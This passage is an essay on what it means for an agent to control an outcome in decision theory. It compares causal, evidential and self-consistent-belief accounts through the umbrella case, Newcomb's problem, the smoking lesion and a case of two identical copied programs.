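# What it means for an agent to control an outcome: causal, evidential and self-consistent-belief accounts in decision theory

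## What decision theory means by control

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what will result. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists her options, scores each by how probable and how good its possible results are, and picks the one with the highest score. Philosophers have argued for half a century about how to score the options. They have said much less about what belongs on the list, or about how far an agent's control extends beyond her own movements, for example to a prediction somebody made yesterday or to facts that depend on what she believes.

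### A walk, an umbrella and two formulas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person deciding whether to bring her umbrella on a long walk. She has two options, "I take the umbrella" and "I leave it at home". An option is a proposition that the agent can make true by deciding to. The relevant states of the world are "it rains" and "it does not rain", and there are three possible outcomes: she stays dry but has an umbrella to carry, she gets wet, or she stays dry with her hands free. The options, the states and the outcomes each form a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and the utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much she values it.

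| | It rains (credence 0.6) | It does not rain (credence 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If she rates the three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

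In a variant of the case, the walker has noticed that she tends to take the umbrella on mornings when rain is coming, perhaps because she half-registers a change in the air. Her credence in rain is 0.8 supposing she takes the umbrella and 0.3 supposing she leaves it. Her act probability for taking it, meaning her credence that she will take it, is 0.6, so her overall credence in rain is still 0.6. Which of these numbers belongs in the sum?

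Decision theorists have two standard accounts of what it means for an agent to control an outcome. P denotes the agent's credences, and u(A, s) the utility of option A's outcome in state s.

Evidential value: V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) × u(A, s)

Causal value: U(A) = Σₛ P(s) × u(A, s)

The evidential formula, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, uses each state's probability conditional on the act, P(s | A), which is P(s and A) divided by P(A). The causal formula, which descends from the statistician Leonard Savage, uses each state's unconditional probability, P(s), and so ignores any evidence the act merely provides about the state. This formula can be called "causal" only if the acts don't influence the states, an assumption Skyrms (1990) makes explicit when he compares the two formulas in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*.

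For the walker, taking the umbrella is worth 5 by either formula. Leaving it has a causal value of 4 and an evidential value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the causal theorist tells her to take it and the evidential theorist tells her to leave it. The evidential value of leaving it is 3 higher than the causal value only because leaving it is good news about the weather. A morning on which she leaves the umbrella is probably dry, although leaving it doesn't affect the weather. Newcomb's problem, the field's most famous thought experiment, has the same structure with a million dollars at stake.

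According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formulas agree when the acts carry no information about the states, though a further condition is needed if act and state together leave the outcome to chance. In another causal formulation, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weight each outcome by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the act. David Lewis showed how to recast their proposal and several others in Savage's terms. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to assigning probabilities to acts at all, because they think someone who is freely deciding should not consult her beliefs about what she will decide. If they are right, the evidential formula cannot be calculated, since it requires dividing by the probability of the act.

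Jeffrey's own word for evidential value is desirability. In Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* the desirability of a proposition is the utility the agent expects, given her credences, on the condition that the proposition is true. Every proposition can have one, whether or not it is an option. A person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, Jeffrey points out, while knowing that she cannot affect the weather. In the altered umbrella case the desirability of "it does not rain" is 8.5, higher than that of either option. (Given a dry day, the probability that she took the umbrella is 0.3, and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5.)

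*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework for describing an agent's beliefs and preferences from the rule for choosing within it. It states the evidential rule as choosing the proposition with the highest desirability. If the walker applied that rule to every proposition in the framework, she would choose a dry day, which is not up to her. The rule makes sense only for propositions that are up to her, so we must also specify which propositions count as her options.

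Savage's framework has the same gap. It counts any function from states to outcomes as an act, including some that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an "act" that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The same entry describes states as the features of the world over which the agent has no control, so the decision table already assumes a notion of control before any expected utility is calculated.

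Jeffrey described the acts available to an agent as propositions "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Skyrms, who quotes the phrase, observes that identifying these propositions takes causal judgment, and that identifying states beyond the agent's influence takes further causal judgment. This is awkward for Jeffrey, who had set out to avoid causally loaded concepts. It also lends some support to the complaint that decision theorists merely stipulate what an agent controls.

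### Which things are up to her

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) tries to explain the relevant sense of "power" by comparing falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person who falls goes down whatever she believes or wants, whereas the way the hiker turns depends on her beliefs and desires and on how these combine into a decision. In that sense, the hiker controls which way she turns. This is a modest sense of control, compatible with her choice being determined. Designers of artificial agents assume that architecture and inputs fix what the agent does, and they still use decision theory.

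Schwarz defines what an agent can do in terms of decisions. A decision is an inner state that beliefs and desires cause and that in turn causes an act. It is available to the agent if some possible variation of her beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she can do whatever some available decision would bring about. The definition includes decisions because a simpler one, on which she can do whatever some variation in her psychological state would bring about, is too broad. It implies that she can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, since having that belief is one such variation, but nobody can adopt the belief by an act of will.

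Schwarz asks whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation of the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia, and leaves the question open. If it is, touching the spider is one of her options and may come out best. Otherwise, the question of whether she ought to touch it doesn't arise. Neither formula helps to settle which variations are possible. Schwarz also says that one should probably exclude "backtracking" readings of "would", on which a different decision today would mean that the past had been different. Excluding them already favours a causal view of what a decision can affect.

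Even when it is clear what an agent can do, the value of an action depends on how it is described. Suppose you come across a blueberry shrub but suspect that the berries are poisonous tutsan. Your credence in tutsan is 0.8, and you value eating a blueberry at 1, being poisoned at −100 and going without at 0. The proposition "I eat a blueberry" has a value of 1 by both formulas, because you are not poisoned in any world where it is true, so it is better than going without. "I eat a berry from this shrub" has a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−100) = −79.8. Eating a blueberry cannot be your option, even if that is what you would be doing.

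Descriptions can also be too loose. If you were rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose, you would sensibly plan to keep them open. If they then closed, it would most likely be by accident. "I close my eyes" would therefore score well under both formulas, although no decision of yours could produce the accident that earns the reward.

Schwarz proposes three conditions on an agent's list of options. He defends them as intuitive and does not claim to prove them. The first, Ability, is that the agent must be able to make each option true. Without it, "I lift off into the sky" might top the hiker's ranking, and she would count as irrational for walking. The second, Cover, is that for anything the agent can make true, there must be an option that would bring it about if chosen. The third, Maximality, is that no option may entail another, so "I raise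 a hand" can't be on a list that already includes "I raise my left hand".

One might also require that the agent be able to become certain of an option simply by deciding on it. This condition rules out the blueberry, but also nearly everything else. "I raise my arms" fails because you are not quite certain that you have working arms. It should fail, because the proposition entails that you are not paralysed. Both formulas would credit the option for that, although wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise your arms. Replacing the option with "I decide to raise my arms" helps less than one might hope. Schwarz borrows from Jeffrey the example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and so, in effect, chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. The marksman could not be certain of any description of his exact decision in terms he would recognise.

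Jeffrey's own answer was to treat a choice as an assignment of probabilities to several propositions. One option for a robot on a possibly slippery floor would be to assign probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put. Schwarz thinks this is partly right but asks where the 0.8 comes from, since the robot should be able to revise it when it learns more about the floor. In his own model, an agent's options are tags in her probability space, one for each decision available to her, with no descriptive content. She learns from experience what tends to follow each tag, as the robot might learn that after a certain tag it moves left nine times in ten. He thinks that in practice, describing options in terms like "I eat a berry from the shrub" usually does no harm.

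The model is ingenious, and I would say plausible for robots, were it not for what happens at its edge.

Suppose a demon monitors your brain and will strike you down the moment you are about to decide to turn left. Your probability space includes the tag for turning left, but you cannot choose it. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to situations in which the agent has full control over her decisions, and he admits that this sets possible counterexamples aside. The theory therefore presupposes control over one's decisions and gives no account of it.

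### Regulation, guidance and dependence on choice

Outside decision theory, people use the word "control" for at least three different things.

A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the sense of regulating it. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target, and switches the heating to reduce the difference. A power cut also influences the temperature, but it doesn't regulate it, because it doesn't act to bring the temperature to a target and hold it there.

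Philosophers of action usually study guidance, the control a person has over her own movements. According to Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, an agent exercises control by making her behaviour match the content of an intention. He gives the example of Frankie, a hopeless batter who lacks this control. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. His intention caused the swing and the swing caused the home run, so causing what one intends is not enough for control. Frankie could not do it again if the ball came an inch higher or a mile an hour faster.

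Shepherd measures an agent's control by how often she succeeds across a large set of varied circumstances in which she has the same intention. Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances, hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 by the strictest standard and 0.82 by the loosest. The figure also depends on which circumstances are in the set, and Shepherd's only general test for a good set is that it should give an interesting measure. Schwarz's account has much the same problem with its "possible variations".

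Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* gives three conditions for guidance: the agent aims at the movement, her success is not a fluke, and that success is explained by her aim and her own body or mind, or by something she uses as a means. The last condition separates guidance from regulation. Digestion is well regulated, and you may even aim to digest when you feel your stomach gurgle, but you don't control digestion because your aim doesn't explain why it succeeds.

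Under the clause about means, an agent can control an outcome through other things and other people. In Kelley's example, a patient intends to kick her leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to oblige her taps her knee. The doctor controls the kick, but the patient does not. If she had known about him and intended to kick by means of his hammer, both of them would have controlled it. Similarly, someone who turns up a thermostat controls the temperature through the thermostat. But changing an intermediary does not always change the outcome. If a technician fits the thermostat with a quieter switch, the room settles at the same temperature as before.

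Decision theory needs the remaining sense of control, in which an outcome depends on the agent's choice. Its formulas compare options, so an outcome matters only to the extent that it differs between them. The walker at her door needs to know whether getting wet depends on what she takes with her. She isn't regulating anything, and her skill at carrying umbrellas is irrelevant. Frankie can face a decision about whether to swing despite his lack of skill, which the calculation represents as a low credence in a hit. Conversely, an agent with excellent control of her arm has nothing to decide about an outcome that will be the same however she moves her arm.

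Kelley describes something close to this sense of control. On this account, one way a success can be more than a fluke is that if the agent had aimed at something else, that would have happened instead. A basketball player who can choose whether to swish a free throw or bounce it in off the backboard has this kind of control, even if she could do it only in very particular conditions. Kelley takes no stand on how to understand such conditionals, and allows that conditional chances might serve better. How we understand them hardly matters for a free throw, but it matters a good deal when the act is a sign of something it does not cause, as with the walker and the rain. Decision theorists disagree about what "depends" means in such cases.

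On the causal reading, an agent controls an outcome if her act can causally influence it, so the walker controls whether she gets wet but not whether it rains. On the evidential reading, an agent controls an outcome, in the sense relevant to choosing, if conditioning on her act changes the outcome's probability. A walker whose credence in rain is 0.8 conditional on one option and 0.3 conditional on the other therefore controls the rain in this sense. On the self-consistent-belief reading, an agent controls whatever depends on which self-consistent belief she adopts. A self-consistent belief is a credence that would be accurate if she held it, even after the world had reacted to her holding it.

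The walker's beliefs about rain don't affect whether it rains, so on this last reading she has no control over the weather. She may still control whether she goes out. If she reliably goes when she is confident of going, and reliably stays in when she is confident of staying in, then either belief would prove accurate, and what happens depends on which one she has. Schwarz included decisions in his definition so that adopting a belief would not count as something an agent can simply do, but the self-consistent-belief reading does count it.

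## Newcomb's problem: causes and evidence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this, and she knows that he is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what she should do.

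| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. The evidential formula uses the probability of each state conditional on the act:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The causal formula uses a single credence that the opaque box is full, whichever act she is assessing. Call it q:

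U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she doesn't need to know q. This is a dominance argument, because in each column of the table the lower row is better by $1,000 and her choice doesn't affect which column she is in.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only very slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If his accuracy is R, one box has the higher evidential value when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and points out that several recent writers make the predictor only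 90% accurate.

The same threshold can be stated in terms of a gap, which is the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box minus the probability that it is full given that she takes both. Taking one box has the higher evidential value exactly when the gap is larger than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the gap is 0.98.

### What each side thinks is up to her

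David Lewis, who would take both boxes, described the dispute as being about what the chooser has a choice over. He wrote that one-boxers see the situation as a choice between a million and a thousand, but he said "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it" about the million. On the causal reading of control, the agent controls only whether she gets the extra thousand. The evidential reading holds that she also controls the contents of the opaque box, because the probability that it contains the million is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.

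One-boxers can accept every causal fact in the story, including that the agent's choice does not affect the past. They can also avoid the word "control" and say only that a rational agent should pursue good evidence. But then they have to explain why she should give a fact she does not control exactly as much weight as the facts she does control.

The two formulas conflict only if her choice is still informative once she has taken account of everything else she knows. Neal makes this an explicit condition of the problem and shows how easily a story can violate it. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle called Cassandra predicts the choices of game-show contestants with 99% accuracy. Cassandra asked one contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her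 opaque box is empty. Taking the thousand as well then scores higher on both formulas. The problem therefore requires the agent to believe that the predictor is 99% accurate in her own case, given her history, her headache and whichever way she is currently leaning, and not only across the population.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

Few people have firm intuitions about predictors, so philosophers often turn to a medical case with the same structure. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a certain gene (a lesion in some versions) tends to cause both smoking and cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking and would hate to have cancer must decide whether to smoke.

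Suppose half the population has the gene, 80% of those with it smoke, and 20% of those without it do. The risk of cancer is 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without it, so the probability of cancer is 0.42 among smokers and 0.18 among abstainers. Suppose also that smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer −100. Based on the population's figures, smoking has an evidential value of 10 − 42 = −32 and abstaining has a value of −18, so she should abstain according to the evidential formula. The causal formula uses the overall risk of 0.3 for both acts, which gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, so according to it she should smoke.

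The evidential account of control seems least plausible in this case. She was born either with the gene or without it, and it seems absurd to give up the pleasure of smoking to make it more likely that she was born without it. Most defenders of evidential theory agree that she should smoke, and they deny that their theory implies otherwise.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains how the correlation can disappear. Among people who have the gene, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people who lack it, so once we condition on the gene, smoking is no evidence about cancer. The agent may not know whether she has the gene, but if it leads people to smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle" that gives this defence its name), she can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Suppose she has the craving, and her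 credence that she has the gene rises to 0.8. It stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so her risk of cancer is 0.42 either way. Smoking is now worth −32 and abstaining −42, so the evidential theorist smokes.

A structural model of the case lends this some support. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes an equation for each variable as a function of its direct causes. If an agent follows either theory, her act depends only on that theory and her beliefs about the world. If the gene affects neither, it has no effect on whether she smokes. The correlation in the population must then come from people who decide in some other way, and she has little reason to infer her own risk from theirs. Sjölander doesn't draw this conclusion, because he defines evidential theory in terms of population averages, and on that definition its followers do rely on the raw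 statistics.

Vassend objects that evidential theorists who condition on the craving are imitating causal reasoning, because they are in effect holding fixed the variables that confound the correlation. A fair reply is that an agent should condition on everything she knows, including a craving if she has one, so she doesn't have to select it for its causal role. But she may not always know something that lets her hold the confounding variables fixed.

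Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices are influenced by things other than their desires. Paul Horwich replied that we can criticise an act for resting on irrational beliefs even if it was the correct act given those beliefs. On that view, a smoker who abstains because she has overlooked her own craving has made a mistake about probabilities, and her decision rule is not at fault. Horwich's reply is persuasive for an agent who could have noticed the craving, but less so for one who really cannot tell what she desires.

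### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent in Newcomb's problem always has a tickle, even though the problem doesn't mention one. Something about her must enable the predictor to foresee her choice. If she is rational, it can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she can find out what those are. Knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle, would then remove the correlation between her act and the contents of the box. Jeffrey similarly held that the credences that matter are the ones she has at the end of deliberation, and he thought that by then her act gives her no further evidence about the contents.

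Neither of them explained how deliberation reaches that point. Skyrms built a model of the process, which Huttegger (2023) revises in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In both models, the agent's probability that she will take both boxes rises while taking both has the higher evidential value and falls while taking one does. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the gap is above 0.001, so the outcome depends on how the gap changes as she deliberates.

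If the gap stays at 0.98, her act probability for taking both boxes falls until she is sure she will take one. But a fixed gap ignores Eells's point that she is learning about herself. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. If she begins at even odds, the gap is large, so she moves towards one box. As she becomes surer, the gap shrinks, and just before she reaches certainty it falls to 0.001. The two options then look equally good to her, so she stops. If she moved any further towards one box, taking both would look better and she would move back.

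For example, suppose her act probability for taking both boxes is x and the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.98 at even odds. She settles at about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will. Skyrms concluded that self-knowledge doesn't reliably lead the evidential theorist to the causal verdict.

Eells answered that an agent under pressure to act would not remain undecided. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of her credences or utilities, so adding it produces a new decision theory instead of defending the old one. He changes the assumption about the gap instead. Skyrms had assumed that deliberation ends exactly when the agent is sure what she will do, but she can learn all she can from her inclinations and still be undecided. Huttegger's model therefore treats the gap as a separate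 quantity that keeps shrinking as she deliberates, whatever her act probability is, and stays at zero once it gets there.

She may still drift towards one box at first. But the gap keeps closing, and once it falls below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher value and her act probability for taking both climbs to 1. In the simplest version of the model, she ends up giving even odds that the million is there. Huttegger traces this odd result to a simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities add up to 1. If they can vary separately, then on one natural way of filling in the details, she ends up sure that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

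The model also explains why Skyrms's agent had not finished deliberating when she got stuck. Her options were tied, but her act was still evidence about what was in the box. If that evidence had become any weaker, she would have started moving towards taking both boxes.

The gap presumably closes because, once the agent knows which act her reasons favor, doing the opposite would be a slip, and a slip is little evidence of what a predictor who had studied her reasons wrote down. The conclusion that an evidential reasoner takes both boxes depends mostly on this assumption. When the gap is zero, the evidential formula reduces to the causal one, and dominance favors taking both boxes. Huttegger has shown that if the correlations vanish, the agent's deliberation will not get stuck before it reaches that choice.

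Huttegger does not claim that they always vanish. They will persist if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection. He says an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends purely on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she has learned all she can about her own attitudes and still takes her act as evidence about what is in the box, she believes something else is influencing her choice. So causal and evidential decision theory conflict only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

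This reconciliation is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, with these sums of money the gap has to fall from 0.98 to below 0.001, so if a hidden influence gave the predictor even a tiny advantage, taking one box would still have the higher evidential expected value. Second, an agent who meets Neal's condition puts the predictor's accuracy at 99% whatever she learns about herself, whereas Huttegger's agent with integrity starts out facing Newcomb's problem but no longer faces it by the end of her deliberation.

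Still, the argument somewhat weakens the evidential reading. Her act is evidence about the box only to the extent that it comes from something her own reasons don't reveal, so if she controls the million in this sense, she does so through the part of her choice that she understands least.

### Making the decision the common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues for taking one box without giving up causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His argument depends on distinguishing an act from the decision that produces it, which is a mental state made up of beliefs, desires and the resulting intention.

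Spohn begins with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on what you do at noon. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can see this in advance, it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. If you decide in this sense to drink before midnight comes, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and, the next day, the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, deciding to drink is the better choice.

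Spohn compares Newcomb's problem with three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, you should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, then a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story. He argues that the two have the same structure if the agent's decision causes both her act and the prediction. Her decision to take one box, rather than the act itself, then causes the predictor to put the million there, and the causation runs forwards in time.

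Spohn's agent causally controls the contents of the box through her decision. This is difficult to reconcile with the timing, because she may first hear of the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this on reflection, much as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they already hold and come to the opposite conclusion.

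Neal's objection is hard to answer. If the agent can still change her mind at the boxes, the decision she makes there comes too late to influence the prediction. If she can't, she is finding out what she already decided and has no choice left to make. Spohn's argument does work for an agent who hears about the game before the predictor examines her, but a two-boxer can agree with him about that case. This is why Neal's version gives participants ample time to think after the boxes have been filled.

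### Causation from the deliberator's standpoint

Huw Price makes a more radical proposal in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), which starts with a bet on a fair coin. God offers you $100 if you bet on heads and win, or $50 if you bet on tails and win, so a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Then Satan, who has a crystal ball and is telling the truth, tells you that on the occasions when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. If you go by this information, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50.

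Lewis held that your credence in an event should normally match what you know of its chance, but he made an exception for evidence of the kind a crystal ball might give. Your credence should then follow the evidence, which suggests betting on tails. Now suppose you are also free not to bet, so that Satan's information concerns what happens if you do. Your act then carries news about the outcome, and Lewis designed his causal theory to ignore news of that kind. His theory of choice therefore appears to recommend heads, while his account of chance appears to recommend tails. Lewis noticed that cases of foreknowledge were troublesome, but said he had no firm views about them and set them aside.

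Price resolves the tension in favour of the evidence. He borrows an idea from Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what credences to have given one's evidence, so that chance and reasonable credence cannot differ. Price similarly defines causal dependence by appeal to an expert. An outcome depends causally on an act if and only if an expert, deliberating about the act from the agent's own standpoint, would take the act to change the outcome's probability. On this definition, the contents of the opaque box depend causally on the agent's choice, as long as the choice is evidence for her. Whether she has the smoking gene does not depend causally on her choice, because her craving already gives her any evidence her choice could. The causal and evidential readings of control then coincide.

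Price allows those who prefer the ordinary notion of causation to keep it instead of adopting the new definition, provided they accept that causal theory has exceptions, just as Lewis accepted exceptions for chance. Either way, he thinks, the agent should take one box. He also challenges two-boxers to explain why causation, as they understand it, should govern rational choice when it conflicts with the evidence. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Price thinks the deadlock is worse for Lewis's side, because Lewis had required anyone who calls something "chance" to show first that knowledge of it could constrain rational credence, and a causal theorist ought to meet a similar demand.

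The analogy between the coin and the boxes is imperfect. Someone who bets on tails and wins would not have won more by betting on heads, but someone who takes one box and finds the million would, on the ordinary understanding, have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Price sees that a causal theorist might for this reason bet on tails and still take two boxes. He rejects the ordinary understanding and holds that if she had taken both boxes, she would have found the opaque one empty.

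The remaining disagreement is about that one conditional, which is false if we hold fixed what the predictor did yesterday and probably true if we let it vary with her choice. The coin makes it understandable to let the predictor's action vary, and shows that Lewis had an unsettled problem, but it gives a two-boxer no compelling reason to stop holding that action fixed.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

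People who take one box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis answered that the predictor had decided in advance to reward irrationality. James Joyce, another causal theorist, says that even the successful one-boxer's choice cost her $1,000. Spohn gave Lewis's answer for decades but now finds it self-pitying.

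The averages alone don't show what an agent controls. In the smoking case, 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of abstainers, so abstainers could also cite their better average results. But that difference doesn't show that abstaining gives a person control over her genes. Comparing people who chose differently shows which group does better, but not whether a member of one group would have done better by choosing as the other group did.

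Sjölander replaces this comparison with the more exact question of which decision theory would leave people with the most money if a policymaker could cause everyone to follow it, perhaps through education. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the act has no effect on the prediction, but the agent's decision theory may have one. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction if everyone followed causal rather than evidential theory. Moving everyone from evidential to causal theory gains each person x and costs her Δ × z on average, so causal theory does better if Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums.

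Suppose one predictor relies on age, sex and education, and is 99% accurate because one-boxers and two-boxers in this population happen to differ in those respects. If the policymaker teaches everyone evidential theory, his predictions stay the same and everyone is $1,000 poorer than they would have been under causal theory. Another predictor relies on eye movements and brain activity caused by following one theory or the other. If his predictions remain 99% accurate after the teaching, Δ is 0.98 and evidential theory leaves people $979,000 better off on average than causal theory would. Before the policymaker intervened, one-boxers were richer than two-boxers by the same amount in both populations.

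The question about riches can bear on control only if we ask it about decision theories rather than acts. In the second population, whoever controls which theory people follow also controls the money, through ordinary causes. A two-boxer can accept this. It doesn't follow that an agent already at the boxes has the same power over the prediction, unless choosing now could change what she was like when the predictor examined her. Sjölander's result also assumes that people have correct beliefs about the population, and that the predictor treats any two theories the same if they recommend the same act.

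Price sorts cases by a similar test, asking whether evidential theorists would still end up richer if agents' policies were assigned at random. If they would not, he denies that the act is evidence from the agent's own standpoint and sides with the causal theorist. By that test, Price should take both boxes when the predictor relies on education, even though the population's statistics are the same as in the original problem.

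A version of the problem with transparent boxes gives a further reason not to treat riches as decisive. People who would leave the thousand behind even when they can see the million will tend to find the million there, and so end up richer. Yet Neal reports that causal and evidential theorists alike widely think it rational to take both boxes in this version. An evidential theorist who agrees must give the richer people the same answer that Lewis gave her in the original problem.

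Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. He thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could build a moderately accurate predictor today by sorting participants into categories and recording what each category tends to choose. He hopes everyone will agree that the rational choice would then be to take both boxes. A committed evidential theorist can reject this appeal to intuition, since any accuracy above 50.05% is enough for her to take only one box.

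Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate each agent's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and the agent could not tell whether she was the person at the boxes or the simulation run beforehand. If she is the simulation, her decision causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Since she might be the simulation, causal theory recommends taking only that box.

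## Identical programs: control without causation

Neal's simulation argument works only if the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Suppose instead that each wants money only for herself, and that the predictor will switch the simulation off as soon as it has chosen. The simulation then gets no benefit from a full box. An agent who thinks she may be the simulation gains nothing from either choice if she is, and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes if she isn't. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore take both.

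Another case involves two copies of a program, each selfish by stipulation. Some defenders of non-causal control, the disputed idea that an agent can control events her act does not cause, think this case is their best evidence.

### Two rooms and two whiteboards

In one thought experiment, a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, wants money for itself and cares about nobody else, including its copies. Somebody copies it exactly and runs the original and the copy light-years apart in identical simulated rooms. Each must either cooperate, which sends $1,000,000 to the other, or defect, which earns it $1,000. Both know the whole set-up, and both will have chosen before any signal could pass between them. If we call one of them the agent and the other her copy, the agent's payoffs are as follows.

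| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the same four payoffs for a pair of psychological twins and credit David Lewis with showing that the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem.

The causal theorist defects because defecting has a causal value $1,000 higher than cooperating, whatever her credence that the copy will defect. If that credence is 0.99, for example, cooperating has a causal value of $10,000 and defecting $11,000. But $10,000 is a strange figure, since she knows that she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates. The evidential theorist cooperates because she would get $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting.

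Each room also contains a whiteboard, and from the agent's perspective it is as if she could write on the copy's board, light-years away. If she wants the other board to read "Gone fishing", she can write that on her own, and when the two meet afterwards she will find that the copy wrote it too. If she draws a horse with one leg too short, the copy's horse has the same short leg. She could not make the boards differ even if she were offered ten million dollars to do it. Tossing a coin to decide what to write wouldn't help, because the copy's simulated coin lands the same way.

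### From "must match" to "controls"

The argument for cooperating has four steps:

1. The agent and her copy run the same deterministic program on the same input, so their outputs must match.
2. The only possible outcomes are therefore that both cooperate and that both defect.
3. An agent should compare only possible outcomes.
4. She should therefore choose as if she settled what both of them do, and cooperate.

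Nobody disputes that the outputs match, barring a malfunction, but the claim about possible outcomes depends on what "possible" means. If the program does in fact defect on this input, it does so as a matter of logic, and "both cooperate" is just as impossible as "one cooperates and the other defects". In that sense only one outcome is possible, and she has nothing to compare it with. "Possible" must therefore mean something weaker, such as "consistent with what she knows before she decides". She knows that the outputs match but not what they are, so "both cooperate" and "both defect" are both possible in this weaker sense.

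A causal theorist can accept that the outputs will match and still defect. She uses the mismatched outcomes to work out what her own act adds, whatever the copy does, and finds that defecting adds $1,000. She rejects the rule that the comparison should leave out outcomes she knows won't occur, and matching outputs don't establish that rule.

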